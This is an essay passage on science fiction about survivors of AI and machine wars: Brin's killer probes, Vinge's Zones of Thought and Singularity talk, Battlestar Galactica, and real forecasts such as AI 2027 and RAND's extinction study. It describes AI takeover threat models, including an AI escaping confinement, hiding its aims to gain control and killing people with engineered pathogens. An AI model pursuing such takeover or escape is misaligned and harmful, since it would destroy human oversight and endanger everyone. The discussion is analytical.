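Brin returned to the subject in "Latecomers" (2014), where living beings inside an asteroid realise they can't survive a war between machines across the solar system. They use hammers and chisels to carve their history into the rock as an enormous comic strip, according to Poul Anderson Appreciation's *Multiverse* (2014).

### The berserker answer to the silence

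Brin had already considered killer probes as a scientist. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that self-copying probes with rockets no better than ours could explore the Galaxy in under 300 million years. Gizmodo gives Hart's estimates as 650,000 years at a tenth of light speed, or two million with pauses to settle, and Centauri Dreams (2026) gives 150,000 years for ships close to light speed. The Earth is 4.5 billion years old, so such probes would have had plenty of time to get here, and Tipler concluded that no other civilisation exists.

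Sagan and Newman argued, in reply to Tipler, that sensible civilisations would refuse to build self-copying probes. *Science Fiction and the Probe* (Centauri Dreams, 2012) explains that they assumed much faster copying than Tipler did, so that unchecked probes would by now have consumed a large part of the Galaxy's raw material. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) makes a milder argument. Visiting billions of dim stars would probably teach a civilisation little, and the fear of releasing a vast number of intelligent devices, which the paper compares to present worries about AI, could outweigh the benefit.

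This answer works only if every species is sensible. Brin argued that an explanation of the silence shouldn't depend on every species behaving the same way, because a single exception would be enough to end the silence. He called this problem non-exclusiveness. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) extends the argument to other galaxies. If one star in 100 quadrillion had sent out such probes at a tenth of light speed, they could have filled half the visible universe by now.

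Brin's 1983 survey, "The Great Silence", compared the proposed explanations against this principle. Science Frontiers' *The 'great silence'* (1984) quotes its conclusion that only two fitted both the principle and the observations, and that both were "depressing to consider". One was ecological ruin, in which expanding civilisations wreck the worlds they settle. The other was "Deadly Probes". In Brin's description in *Xenology*, a paranoid species fills the Galaxy with self-copying machines that leave simple life alone and listen for radio. When they detect a signal, they home in on it with powerful bombs. One such species is enough, and all others either keep quiet or die soon after inventing radio.

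The most obvious objection is that we are still here. Brin gives *I Love Lucy*, which first aired in 1951, 75 years ago, as an example of a signal we can't call back. A machine D light-years away would have received it after D years, and a missile at a fraction v of light speed would take another D/v years to get here. If the missile flies at 0.1c, any machine within 6.8 light-years has already had time to destroy us. At 0.9c the distance is 35 light-years. If there were an alert killer at every star in the Galaxy, there would be one in our own solar system, and it would have heard us within hours.

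Supporters of the theory can repair it by adding assumptions. Perhaps the machines attack only when a species starts travelling between stars, or perhaps most of them have broken down, as Reynolds's Inhibitors have. They may also have fought each other to exhaustion, as in "Lungfish". Each added assumption makes the theory harder to test. Ellery, however, proposes looking on the Moon, where a visiting probe might have built nuclear reactors. These would have left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium for geologists to find.

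A related theory explains the silence without any malice. Here a copying error produces a probe that no longer recognises its relatives and treats them as raw material, and its descendants eat the rest. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested this with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for predators and prey. In their simplest form, with x prey and y predators, they are

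dx/dt = αx − βxy and dy/dt = δxy − γy,

where α is the rate at which prey multiply, β the rate at which predators eat them, δ the rate at which meals become new predators and γ the rate at which predators die off. The two populations balance at x = γ/δ and y = α/β, and neither number is zero. When prey become scarce, predators starve, and the prey recover. Forgan let both kinds of probe move between stars and found many stable outcomes with large numbers of prey.

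The idea also has a geometric problem. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), by Keith Wiley, describes the original probes as spreading in a growing disk. The predators start later from one point inside it and also have to stop and copy themselves, so their own disk never catches up with the edge. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) criticizes some of Forgan's assumptions but also concludes that predators can't explain the silence. Freitas doubted that predators would appear in time. He estimated that if each probe copies itself, significant evolution takes about a billion years, a hundred times longer than exploring the Galaxy. If probes met to combine their designs, as in sexual reproduction, it might take between one and ten million years.

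This counts against cannibal probes, but it leaves Brin's deadly probes untouched, because those hunt civilisations and don't depend on other machines for food.

Builders might also try to keep control of their probes. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* describes slow, limited copying in which the civilisation that launched the probes can shut down any of them. But the order to shut down travels no faster than light, so the distance that protects the refugees also makes it hard for the makers to stop the machine in time. If probes 10,000 light-years away start copying without limit and double every thousand years, their number can grow a thousandfold while the order is on its way, on top of any growth while the news was travelling home.

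### What changes when ships outrun light

Most screen versions of this war ignore the light-speed limit. In "33", an early episode of the 2003 *Battlestar Galactica*, the Cylons find the human fleet 33 minutes after each jump to a new hiding place. This has happened more than two hundred times in five days, and nobody has slept. The refugees travelling at 0.10c have a generation to prepare for the same kind of attack. Faster-than-light travel makes the chase a crisis that one set of characters can live through, which suits a weekly series with a regular cast.

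Faster-than-light travel also makes a decisive battle possible. Fleets can gather from hundreds of worlds while the news is still fresh, as they do against Omnius and the Reapers, and one defeat or one clever weapon can quickly settle the war. Without faster ships, a commander who wins at one star doesn't learn for years what happened at the next, and a victory leaves the AI's copies elsewhere untouched. That is why neither Bear nor Reynolds can end a war with one big battle.

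In stories with fast travel, the machine often controls it. In past cycles of *Mass Effect*, the Reapers began by seizing the central station of their transport network and shutting the network down, so that each system had to fight alone. Gladstone uses the same tactic against the TechnoCore when she destroys the farcasters. Worlds that had been a single step apart are then years of travel from each other.

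At the end of Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the heroes fight the Blight's fleet by slowing it down. They widen the region of the Galaxy in which nothing can travel faster than light until it covers the fleet. The pursuers survive, but they have to cross the remaining light-years with ordinary engines, and at a tenth of light speed each light-year takes ten years.

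## Why the survivors are not killed at once

Distance explains how a refugee ship can stay ahead of its hunter for sixty years, but not how it escaped. A machine far cleverer than people could wait until nobody was able to escape, and disable the ships before it attacked anything else. Everyone would then die at the start, and there would be no long war. Writers avoid this by holding the machine back, usually in one or more of five ways.

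| What holds the machine back | Examples | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Physical law | Reynolds's and Bear's ships, which can't outrun light | Only helps people who have already left |
| It lacks a human quality | Nomad, whom Kirk argues into blowing itself up | A better mind could learn what it lacks |
| It is divided | The TechnoCore's factions; the rebel Cylons | Its factions may all be dangerous to people |
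| It needs people | The machines of *The Matrix*; Omnius, with its slaves | It can build a replacement |
| It does not care enough | Benford's mechs | Protection ends when people get in the way |

Several of these limits weaken as the machine gets smarter. A superintelligence should be better than anyone at predicting what people will do, so the TechnoCore's failure to foresee Gladstone's decision is a plot convenience. Division among the machines helps the survivors only if some faction has a reason to protect them, since two machines fighting over a planet might kill everyone on it without meaning to. And a machine that depends on human workers will look for a way to stop depending on them.

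Even a superintelligent machine must obey physical laws, so its missiles are still slower than light. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, took this idea further than any other writer on the theme by inventing a law of nature that limits intelligence itself.

### The Zones of Thought

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the Galaxy is divided into four regions, called the Zones of Thought, which limit how intelligent anything inside them can be. In the Unthinking Depths around the galactic centre, a human crew would become too stupid to fly its ship home. The next region out is the Slow Zone, which contains Earth. Human minds work normally there, but true artificial intelligence and faster-than-light travel are impossible. Both are possible in the Beyond, where a huge number of civilisations argue over a shared network. The outermost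 region, the Transcend, is home to superintelligences called Powers, whose activities nobody in the Beyond understands. The characters don't know whether the Zones are natural or somebody made them.

Advanced computers work less and less well as a ship travels inwards, and living brains lose less ability than machines do. People fleeing a superintelligence can therefore reduce its advantage by heading towards the Slow Zone, although their own ship also gets slower and less reliable.

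Straumli Realm, a human civilisation high in the Beyond, sends researchers to an ancient data archive just inside the Transcend. They wake the Blight, which gradually takes over their laboratory without their noticing. Two other self-aware programs of similar origin decide to help the humans before the Blight reaches full strength. When the researchers understand the danger, they flee in two ships. The Blight destroys the one carrying most of the adults. The other escapes with the Olnsdot family, many children in cold sleep, and a weapon called the Countermeasure.

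This second ship lands at the bottom of the Beyond, on a planet whose inhabitants, the Tines, resemble dogs and have roughly medieval technology. A single Tine isn't very bright, but a pack of them forms one intelligent mind. A ruthless faction kills the two parents and captures the children, Jefri and Johanna. A neighbouring kingdom rescues Johanna. Jefri's captors persuade him that this kingdom is the enemy, and both sides begin using the humans' knowledge to learn how to make cannons.

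Meanwhile the Blight takes over Straumli Realm, then other civilisations, brainwashing the inhabitants and seizing their archives. A Power called Old One takes an interest. It rebuilds a man, Pham Nuwen, from remains found in a wrecked spaceship and uses him as its agent. The Blight kills Old One in a surprise attack that also destroys Relay, a company that carries much of the network's traffic. As it dies, Old One loads what it knows into Pham's mind, which nearly kills him. Pham escapes with Ravna Bergsndot, Relay's only human employee, and two plant-like traders called Skroderiders, and they set out in the traders' ship to rescue Jefri.

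Three fleets follow them. One belongs to fanatics who believe that humans spread the Blight and have already destroyed Sjandra Kei, Ravna's home and the largest human civilisation in the Beyond. The second is made up of survivors of Sjandra Kei. The third is silent and controlled by the Blight. On the way, Ravna and Pham learn that the Blight can take over any Skroderider, including the two on board. The survivors of Sjandra Kei sacrifice ships to delay the other two fleets, giving the rescuers time to reach the Tines' planet. One of the traders, Blueshell, dies saving Jefri.

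Pham then sets off the Countermeasure, which widens the Slow Zone by thousands of light-years. This strands the pursuing fleet and destroys the Blight, but it also cuts off thousands of civilisations from the technology they depend on, and trillions of people die. Pham dies too, and the rescued children are left on a planet where no ship can travel faster than light.

The physical limits of the Zones are only part of why anybody survives. The children escape because their ship happens to leave before the Blight reaches full strength, and because minds like the Blight side with the humans. No human in Vinge's novel outwits the Blight or invents the weapon that stops it. Even with these advantages, trillions of people die in the saving of one planet.

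In *The Children of the Sky* (2011), set ten years after the landing, the Blight's fleet is thirty light-years away and probably building engines for slower-than-light flight. At a tenth of light speed it would arrive in three centuries. Ravna plans to use her ship's technical archives to advance the Tines' industry enough to fight it. Then the Zone boundary slips, putting the planet back in the Beyond for a few minutes, and the fleet's estimated distance drops to about twenty light-years. Only the man now in charge of the ship's instruments sees this, and at the end of the book Ravna still believes the fleet is thirty light-years away.

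Nearly half of the rescued children come to think that the fleet is a rescue party and that the Countermeasure was the real evil. They are wrong about the fleet, but their view of the Countermeasure is harder to dismiss, given how many people it killed. Vinge published no further novel in the series, so the fleet never arrives.

Vinge's explanation for why the survivors are not killed at once is consistent, and the machine can't use its intelligence to get around it. But nothing in known physics suggests that thinking gets harder near the middle of the Galaxy. Vinge had to change the laws of nature to give ordinary people a believable chance.

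### The wall across the future

In a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, a year after the novel came out, Vinge explained why he found the problem so hard. Vinge (1993) predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that technology would produce minds greater than human ones within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Those minds would design still better ones, faster and faster. He called the start of this process the Singularity because human ways of predicting the future would stop working at that point.

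Vernor Vinge thought science fiction writers might have been the first to feel the effect. The more carefully they worked out what technology could do, the more often they ran into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set the unimaginable millions of years ahead. Now, he wrote, even a civilisation spread over a few planets belonged to the period after humans.

The Zones seem to be a way around that wall. The Singularity can't happen in the Slow Zone, so human characters can have a history thousands of years long. The dates support this reading, since Vinge lists his 1983 magazine column among the early warnings of the Singularity and first used the Zones in a 1988 novella.

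The talk also makes the survivors' escape look much less likely. Vinge was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who had suggested confining superhuman machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house by people who think a million times more slowly than they do. Within a few years of their own time, the prisoner would find some "helpful advice" that led to freedom. At that ratio, every hour a fleeing crew spent getting on board would give the machine 114 years to think about how to stop them.

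Vinge regarded this as the weaker kind of superhuman mind because it is only a human mind running faster. He doubted that a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought a strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours as ours differs from a dog's, and that most speculation left this difference out. Most of the stories leave it out too. MOSS and the TechnoCore plan far ahead, but a clever person could have made their plans.

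He didn't think laws would help, either. He mentions the ban on thinking machines in *Dune* and argues that the machines' military and economic advantages are so great that a ban would only make sure somebody else built them first. Building safe rules into a machine's mind would make it less capable, and less restricted models would outcompete it.

Vinge thought humanity's physical extinction was possible but might not be the worst outcome. He compared how people might be treated with how they treat animals, and imagined minds of roughly human ability serving as components in larger systems. The Blight's victims are close to such components, since their bodies go on working for it.

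### What a story has to leave out

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that if films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories. He called this the "good-story bias". He asked when his readers had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without being replaced. Such an ending may be far more probable than one in which heroes beat an army of robots, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch".

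Invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose that out of 10,000 imaginable machine takeovers, 9,000 would be over within days and 1,000 would turn into long wars. If novelists wrote about one in a thousand of the short ones and one in ten of the long ones, there would be 9 stories about quick endings and 100 about long wars. Long wars would make up 92% of the stories, although they were only 10% of the possibilities.

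So the number of stories about long wars is almost no evidence of how likely long wars are. But the bias toward good stories doesn't show that a quick ending is likely. It also applies to AI itself, because a machine rebellion makes a better story than a supervolcano or a slow loss of soil. If Bostrom's argument is a reason to dismiss long wars against machines, it is also some reason to be wary of how easily any war against machines comes to mind.

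Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, thought that correcting for this one distortion wasn't enough. A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, but a novelist has to choose one, even if the characters don't know what will happen. He illustrated this with a parody in which a hero carries a weapon aboard an alien ship, and the weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45%.

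He also put the point in terms of information. If it takes a hundred yes-or-no answers to single out one detailed future, only four candidates remain after 98. Asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" skips the 98 answers that should come first. It also leads the listener to picture robot armies defeating humanity after a long struggle, when the listener should also consider "a superintelligence snapping nanotechnological fingers".

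Yudkowsky admitted to making the same mistake about one of Vinge's own characters. Somebody had argued that Vinge didn't expect much from connecting brains to computers, since Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in his novel *Marooned in Realtime*, isn't very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character. The only real fact was that Vinge had chosen to write Tunç that way. Vinge may have done so for the same reason he invented the Zones, since a fully equipped Tunç would have been difficult to fit into a story with ordinary people.

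### Quick endings

Writers on AI risk often distinguish fast and slow takeovers. In a fast one, an AI system goes from harmless to unstoppable within perhaps hours or months, leaving people little chance to respond. In a slow one, people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported in September that researchers at the AI company Anthropic were warning that rogue superintelligence could destroy humanity. It described two broad dangers, people using powerful AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. Only the second resembles the plot of these novels.

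The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In its "race" ending, the United States is too worried about China to slow down, and people trust the AI more each week that it does nothing terrible. By 2030 its influence over political institutions is so complete that few people would resist it. For about three months, an AI called Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. When the remaining people get in its way, it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly in major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray once almost everyone is infected.

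In *AI 2027*, most people die within hours. Drones then kill the survivors, such as sailors on submarines and people in bunkers, and the story covers their deaths in a single clause. The people of Reynolds's Sun Hollow also live in a bunker, but they last for forty years. The difference is that Consensus-1, the AI in *AI 2027*, attacks only after it has taken over the world's institutions and built its own industry, so nobody is left to organise an escape and it has no unfinished project that might need human workers.

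In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, an expert answering a survey describes both *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and *AI 2027* as accounts of quick extinction by a rogue AI. The expert contrasts them with "Gradual Disempowerment", in which extinction happens gradually.

Yudkowsky's criticism of fiction also applies to *AI 2027*, whose dozen weapons, chemical trigger and submarines are details of one story chosen from an enormous number of possible ones. Its creators took some precautions against this. They wrote the scenario one period at a time without aiming for a particular ending, threw away a complete draft and started again, and offered prizes for the best alternatives. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level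 AI at publication, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

Their predictions for 2025 have done fairly well. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measurable parts of AI progress were moving at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that rate, the developments that the scenario places between April 2025 and the end of 2027 would have taken until about the middle of 2029. By the summer, their expected dates had moved slightly closer again and they were somewhat more confident in them, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Forecasters at FutureSearch, who had reviewed the original models and expected slower progress, wrote a year later that many of the specific predictions seemed "scarily close to our reality".

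None of this tests the forecast's ending, which depends on separate arguments about what a superintelligent AI would do with its power and whether a dozen diseases could reach everyone. A forecast can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about either of these.

### Could a machine kill everybody?

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objects that only one side in *AI 2027* gets the new powers. He points out that technology able to produce such weapons would also give humanity defences far beyond today's, and concludes that killing everyone with diseases is "far from the slam-dunk" the scenario describes. He wants individuals to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them.

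Kokotajlo replied in a discussion titled *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that in the race ending nobody works out how to make an AI loyal. He and Vitalik Buterin seem to disagree mainly about this. If defenders have AI that works for them, the enemy is divided and people have a powerful ally, as they do in Vinge. Better technology doesn't help the defenders if every advanced AI has the same flaw, because the other side then controls all of it.

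A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at the RAND Corporation tried to disprove the claim that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They assumed that the AI wanted to kill everyone and asked only whether it could. Vermeer (2025), in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, summarises their findings on three methods of killing.

Nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, too few to hit everyone or to make all its farmland radioactive. Disease is more dangerous, but a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the species. To get below that, an attacker would have to kill all but about one person in a million. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) reports that the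 RAND team couldn't rule this method out. The team thought a combination of pathogens might come close, but that some communities would isolate themselves and the AI would have to reach them separately. Ordinary global warming would leave habitable places near the poles, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could leave none.

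Vermeer lists four things the AI would need:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that would cause it, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to get people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep going without people, since it would still have to finish off the survivors after society had collapsed.

The novels usually assume the last requirement, that the AI can maintain itself without humans. Berserkers repair themselves, and Benford's mechs have a whole industry of their own. An AI that depended on human power stations and chip factories would cripple itself by killing their workers. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 avoids this by building its own factories before it kills people.

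The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, replied that RAND had asked the wrong question. It criticised the team for assuming that a superintelligence would use only three methods already known to people, but its main objection was that a superintelligence could take control before causing extinction. Conquerors seldom take a territory by killing everyone in it. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, so roughly 0.01% of the population had to die. Once a machine had full control of humanity, it could cause extinction by any means and at any pace.

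This weakens RAND's point about isolated communities, because people can cut themselves off during a plague only if they are still free to do so. The history of the occupied Netherlands also supports the argument, since the Nazis murdered about 100,000 Dutch Jews after the surrender.

But the comparison only holds if people surrender. The Dutch army gave up because its commanders expected most of the country to survive occupation. People who knew that the machine intended to kill them all would gain nothing by surrendering and would have every reason to scatter and fight. To get them to surrender, the machine would have to hide its aim or offer convincing terms. One reader of the reply complained that it contains no method RAND had overlooked. The Observatory concedes that its scenario is speculative and that calculations can't settle the matter.

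The same argument is also a reason to think people might live through a takeover. If a machine can gain control without much killing, it doesn't have to exterminate anyone to be safe, and what happens next depends on what it wants. The Observatory itself says only that extinction would follow "if desired". People might live on as the machine's subjects, as they do on Omnius's planets, and there would then be no war for them to survive.

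### The quarrel over *The Terminator*

Journalists often mention *The Terminator* when they write about these dangers, and many people who worry about AI wish they wouldn't. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that the comparison had damaged work on AI risk, because it made people think of robots with "a deep loathing for humanity". Yudkowsky complained in 2018 about journalists who illustrated every article on the subject with a picture from the films.

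In a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a pseudonymous writer called skluug argued, against critics who reject the comparison, that AI risk is very much like *The Terminator*. The argument needs only two premises, that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat to its survival, not because it hates them, and the same motive worries the critics.

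In skluug's view, the time travel in the Terminator films is silly but beside the point, and their treatment of superintelligence is a more serious failing. Skynet is supposed to be "a new order of intelligence", but it does nothing especially clever, and people can fight it on fairly equal terms. This is because of the plot, skluug argues, since "there would be no movie if humans didn't stand a chance". Real AI risk would then be "worse than Terminator".

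The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a slower failure than a sudden takeover by a single machine, in which many AI systems seek influence until society breaks down. An article in Vox by Dylan Matthews presented this as a "creepier" alternative to *The Terminator*, with machines that win by persuading people. Christiano called this a misunderstanding and said that his idea of influence included control of the military, which means the slower failure could also involve armed machines.

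skluug had a practical argument too. If experts tell people that the danger is nothing like the film, and then describe machines that wipe out humanity, their audience will suspect them of hiding something. The philosopher Toby Ord credits the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* with helping to win political support for tracking asteroids. Yudkowsky's worry about stories that set the terms of a debate points the other way, and what audiences actually take from such films is a question for surveys.

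skluug defends the film's account of why a machine might turn on people, while Yudkowsky attacks its account of the war that follows. Both can be right, because the two premises don't determine how long the fighting would last or whether anyone would be able to fight.

### What each ending takes for granted

How quickly a machine gains control does not determine how quickly it kills.

| Scenario | How the machine gains control | How people die | What has to be true |
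|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's "nanotechnological fingers" | Almost instantly | Almost instantly | Intelligence quickly gives enormous physical power |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Over years, by earning trust | Within hours, then drones kill the rest | No advanced AI is loyal to people, and machines can run their own industry |
| Existential Risk Observatory | By a show of force and persuasion | At any time, if at all | People give in, and control lasts |
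| RAND's three methods | Only over the systems it uses as weapons | From one catastrophe, with survivors likely in most cases | The machine has no better methods than the ones people know |
| The novels | Never completely | Over decades or millennia | Some people are out of reach, and the machine still wants them dead |

The novels need the most conditions. The machine has to be strong enough to destroy a civilisation but unable to prevent an escape. It must want to chase a handful of people for centuries, even if they are no threat. The survivors must also have somewhere to live that the machine doesn't already control. Vinge explains this with the Zones, and Reynolds with old, failing machines.

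People would also have to settle space before the machine attacks, and the real world is far behind the stories in this. About ten people live in orbit at a time, and they depend on supplies from Earth. On RAND's figures, a group that could restart the species would need a few thousand members, and it would have to make its own air, food and spare parts. Vinge expected superhuman minds to arrive before any such colony, so he placed even interplanetary civilisations in the age after humans. If he was right about the order, everyone would still be on one planet when a hostile machine attacked.

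## How the survivors live and how the wars end

Survivors who escape aboard a few ships have to eat, sleep, make laws and decide whom to trust. *Battlestar Galactica* spends more time on these problems than any other work of this kind. Glen A. Larson created the first version in 1978, and Ronald D. Moore ran the remake from 2003 to 2009 with producer David Eick. In both, the Cylons destroy humanity's home worlds, the Twelve Colonies, in a surprise attack. The warship *Galactica* then leads a fleet of civilian ships in search of the legendary planet Earth.

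| | 1978–1979 | 2003–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the Cylons | An extinct reptilian race | The people of the Colonies, who used them as slaves |
| Before the attack | A thousand years of war | One war, then forty years of silence |
| The trick | A false offer of peace | Malware in the Colonies' defence computers |
| Why the *Galactica* survives | Its commander distrusts the peace and has his pilots ready | Nobody ever linked its old computers to a network |
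| What Cylons look like | Metal robots | Metal robots, and twelve models that pass as human |

In Larson's version, the humans' main failing is that they trust the enemy. Their leaders accept the peace offer, and shortly after the massacre the new council wants to disarm to show the Cylons that the refugees are harmless. Early in 2008 Moore complained to three law professors, Solove, Desai and Hoffman, that the civilians in the original were "always wrong" and the military always wiser.

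His own version puts more of the blame on the humans. After the first war the Cylons disappear for forty years, and their next attack succeeds partly because people have grown careless. A Cylon who looks like a woman seduces the scientist Gaius Baltar, who gives her access to the defence network, and her malware cripples most of the fleet. The *Galactica*, which was due to become a museum, still works.

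Laura Roslin, the education secretary, becomes president because the 42 people ahead of her are dead or missing. When the Cylons find the civilian ships, she orders those that can travel faster than light to leave and abandons the rest. About fifty thousand people escape.

### Constant flight

In the episode "33", the Cylons attack the fleet every 33 minutes. The fleet loses the *Olympic Carrier*, a liner with 1,345 people aboard, on its 238th jump, and the attacks stop. When the liner reappears three hours later, Roslin and William Adama, the *Galactica*'s commander, conclude that the Cylons are using it to track the fleet and order their pilots to destroy it.

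The rest of the fleet holds nearly 48,000 people, so destroying the liner saves more lives on average if the chance that the Cylons are following it and would kill everyone is above about 3%. The attacks stopped while the ship was missing, so the chance is surely higher than that.

Moore didn't want the decision to feel like a calculation. In his script, the pilot clearly sees people through the windows before he fires. The network objected, so the broadcast version leaves it unclear whether anyone is inside, although the effects supervisor slipped in a faint movement behind the glass. Moore picked 33 minutes because it is long enough for a snack or a shower but too short for real sleep.

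*Battlestar Galactica*'s opening titles show the number of survivors each week. Moore told the Los Angeles Times (*'Battlestar Galactica' finale*, 2009) that keeping the count took people on the set, in the script office and in post-production. The count is 47,973 at the end of "33", after the fleet's first birth, and has fallen by about a fifth, to roughly 38,000, when the journey ends some four years later.

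When the law professors Solove, Hoffman and Desai asked why anyone in the fleet still goes to work, Eick said that people in desperate conditions take comfort in having a job to do. In the writers' view, he said, they work "because to not do it is to die on some level". Moore recalled a scene in which a politician points at a gardener and asks why he bothers. The writers never worked out the fleet's economy. They began with rationing and barter, found barter awkward to film, and went back to money without deciding what gave it value.

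Ordinary life stays mostly off screen. To sell the series, the producers had promised the network a school ship and a shopping-mall ship, but new sets cost too much. Viewers see this flight mainly from the point of view of officers and politicians, who know what is going on.

A scout finds a bleak but habitable planet, and Baltar runs for president on a promise to settle there. Roslin thinks stopping will get everyone killed, and her side tries to rig the vote, but she gives way when Adama finds out. Baltar wins the fleet's most important election because the survivors are exhausted. Most of them settle on the planet, which they call New Caprica, and a year later the Cylons arrive and occupy it. Roslin was right about the danger, so a stolen election would probably have saved thousands of lives, but it would also have taught the survivors that their votes counted only when their leaders agreed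 with them.

### Hiding in silence

New Caprica seemed safe because it lay inside a nebula that confused the Cylons' sensors. But just after the election, a nuclear warhead destroyed one of the fleet's ships. A Cylon force more than a light-year away detected the radiation when it arrived about a year later and followed it back. Light lag gives refugees a head start in other stories, but here it means an explosion can reveal their location long after they have stopped worrying about it.

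A settlement that gives itself away cannot jump away as a fleet can, so the people of Sun Hollow in *Inhibitor Phase* treat a stray radio signal as a threat to everyone. If the yearly risk of exposure is 1%, a community has a 67% chance of staying hidden for forty years and a 13% chance for two hundred. The survivors have to stay hidden indefinitely, whereas a machine with a secret plan has to keep the secret only until it attacks.

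Silence also cuts survivors off from one another. Two hidden colonies that could help each other can't safely make contact, and neither can find out whether it is the last.

### Suspicion of one's own people

Soon after the attack, Adama finds an anonymous note saying there are only twelve Cylon models. Each model has many copies, and when one dies its memories pass into a new body. One of Adama's pilots, Sharon Valerii, is a Cylon and doesn't know it.

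The first man accused of being a Cylon is Aaron Doral, a public relations specialist. Baltar denounces him without any evidence, and the crew leave him behind on a space station. Doral really is a Cylon, which the crew learn when another copy of him blows himself up aboard the *Galactica*. Because the accusation was correct, they might wrongly conclude that they can trust accusations made without evidence.

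Saberhagen's "goodlife" choose to serve the berserkers, but a traitor in Moore's series may be a Cylon without knowing it, so an honest denial proves nothing. The inquiry into the bombing on the *Galactica* soon becomes a witch-hunt. Moore told Solove and colleagues that he was thinking of how readily Americans went along with their government after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The fleet gradually returns to ordinary law, and the court that tries Baltar for his conduct on New Caprica acquits him.

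The hardest case is the episode "Flesh and Bone". A captured Cylon, Leoben, claims to have hidden a nuclear bomb in the fleet. Adama reminds the interrogator, Kara Thrace, that the prisoner is a machine, and her guards beat him and hold his head under water. The bomb doesn't exist. Roslin promises to spare him, then has him thrown out of an airlock, and Thrace prays for him. Moore wanted viewers to start on Thrace's side and become unsure, and he avoided giving a verdict on torture. According to Eick, the script caused the worst argument the producers ever had with the network. The producers defended the violence by arguing that Leoben was not a person, although the episode was meant to make viewers doubt that.

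After the fleet escapes from New Caprica, a secret jury hunts down people who worked for the occupiers and puts them out of the airlock. It nearly kills Felix Gaeta, an officer in Baltar's government who had been passing information to the resistance. Roslin, president again, responds with a general amnesty because the fleet, with some 41,000 people left, can't spare everyone that a thorough search for the guilty would condemn.

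### The plan nobody had

*Battlestar Galactica*'s opening titles told viewers that the Cylons "have a plan". In 2017 Moore told a festival audience in Austin that there had never been one. SlashFilm's *Not Even The Writers Knew The Cylons' Plan In Battlestar Galactica* gives the fullest account. The sequence needed a strong last line, Eick suggested the one about the plan, and Moore objected that the Cylons had no plan. "Trust me, this is marketing," Eick replied. "We'll figure it out later."

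Eick later gave a gentler account, in which the plan "kept shifting". After the second season ended in March 2006, Moore was exhausted and said he couldn't face another. He and Eick began discussing a season set partly aboard the Cylon ships, and Eick dates the plan to those discussions. Neither man says the plan existed when the titles first promised it.

Viewers could see the changes as they happened. A critic at Strange Horizons wrote of the end of the second season that the Cylons had "gone and got themselves a new plan". Other major parts of the story were also decided late. In CinemaBlend's *Full Interview With Battlestar Galactica's Ron Moore And David Eick*, from early 2009, Moore said the idea of revealing four trusted characters as Cylons came to him in a writers' meeting, as the team was struggling to end the third season. He also said they had settled on the series' ending about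 two years before it aired.

In April 2009 Jane Espenson, who wrote the television film *The Plan*, promised Neuman (2009) that it would finally explain the Cylons' schemes. That summer she told Ullrich that the idea had probably come from the network, that the film followed only two Cylons, and that it was a chance to tie up loose ends. The A.V. Club's *Battlestar writers finally admit that the Cylons never had “a plan”* describes the film as more or less conceding Moore's point, because it showed the Cylons to be as confused as their makers.

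The improvisation helped the story in one way, by letting the Cylons change their minds, which machines with a finished plan would have had no reason to do. Moore's Cylons start out unanimous, but their models begin to vote against one another, and by the last season some of them want peace with humans.

### An evening at the United Nations

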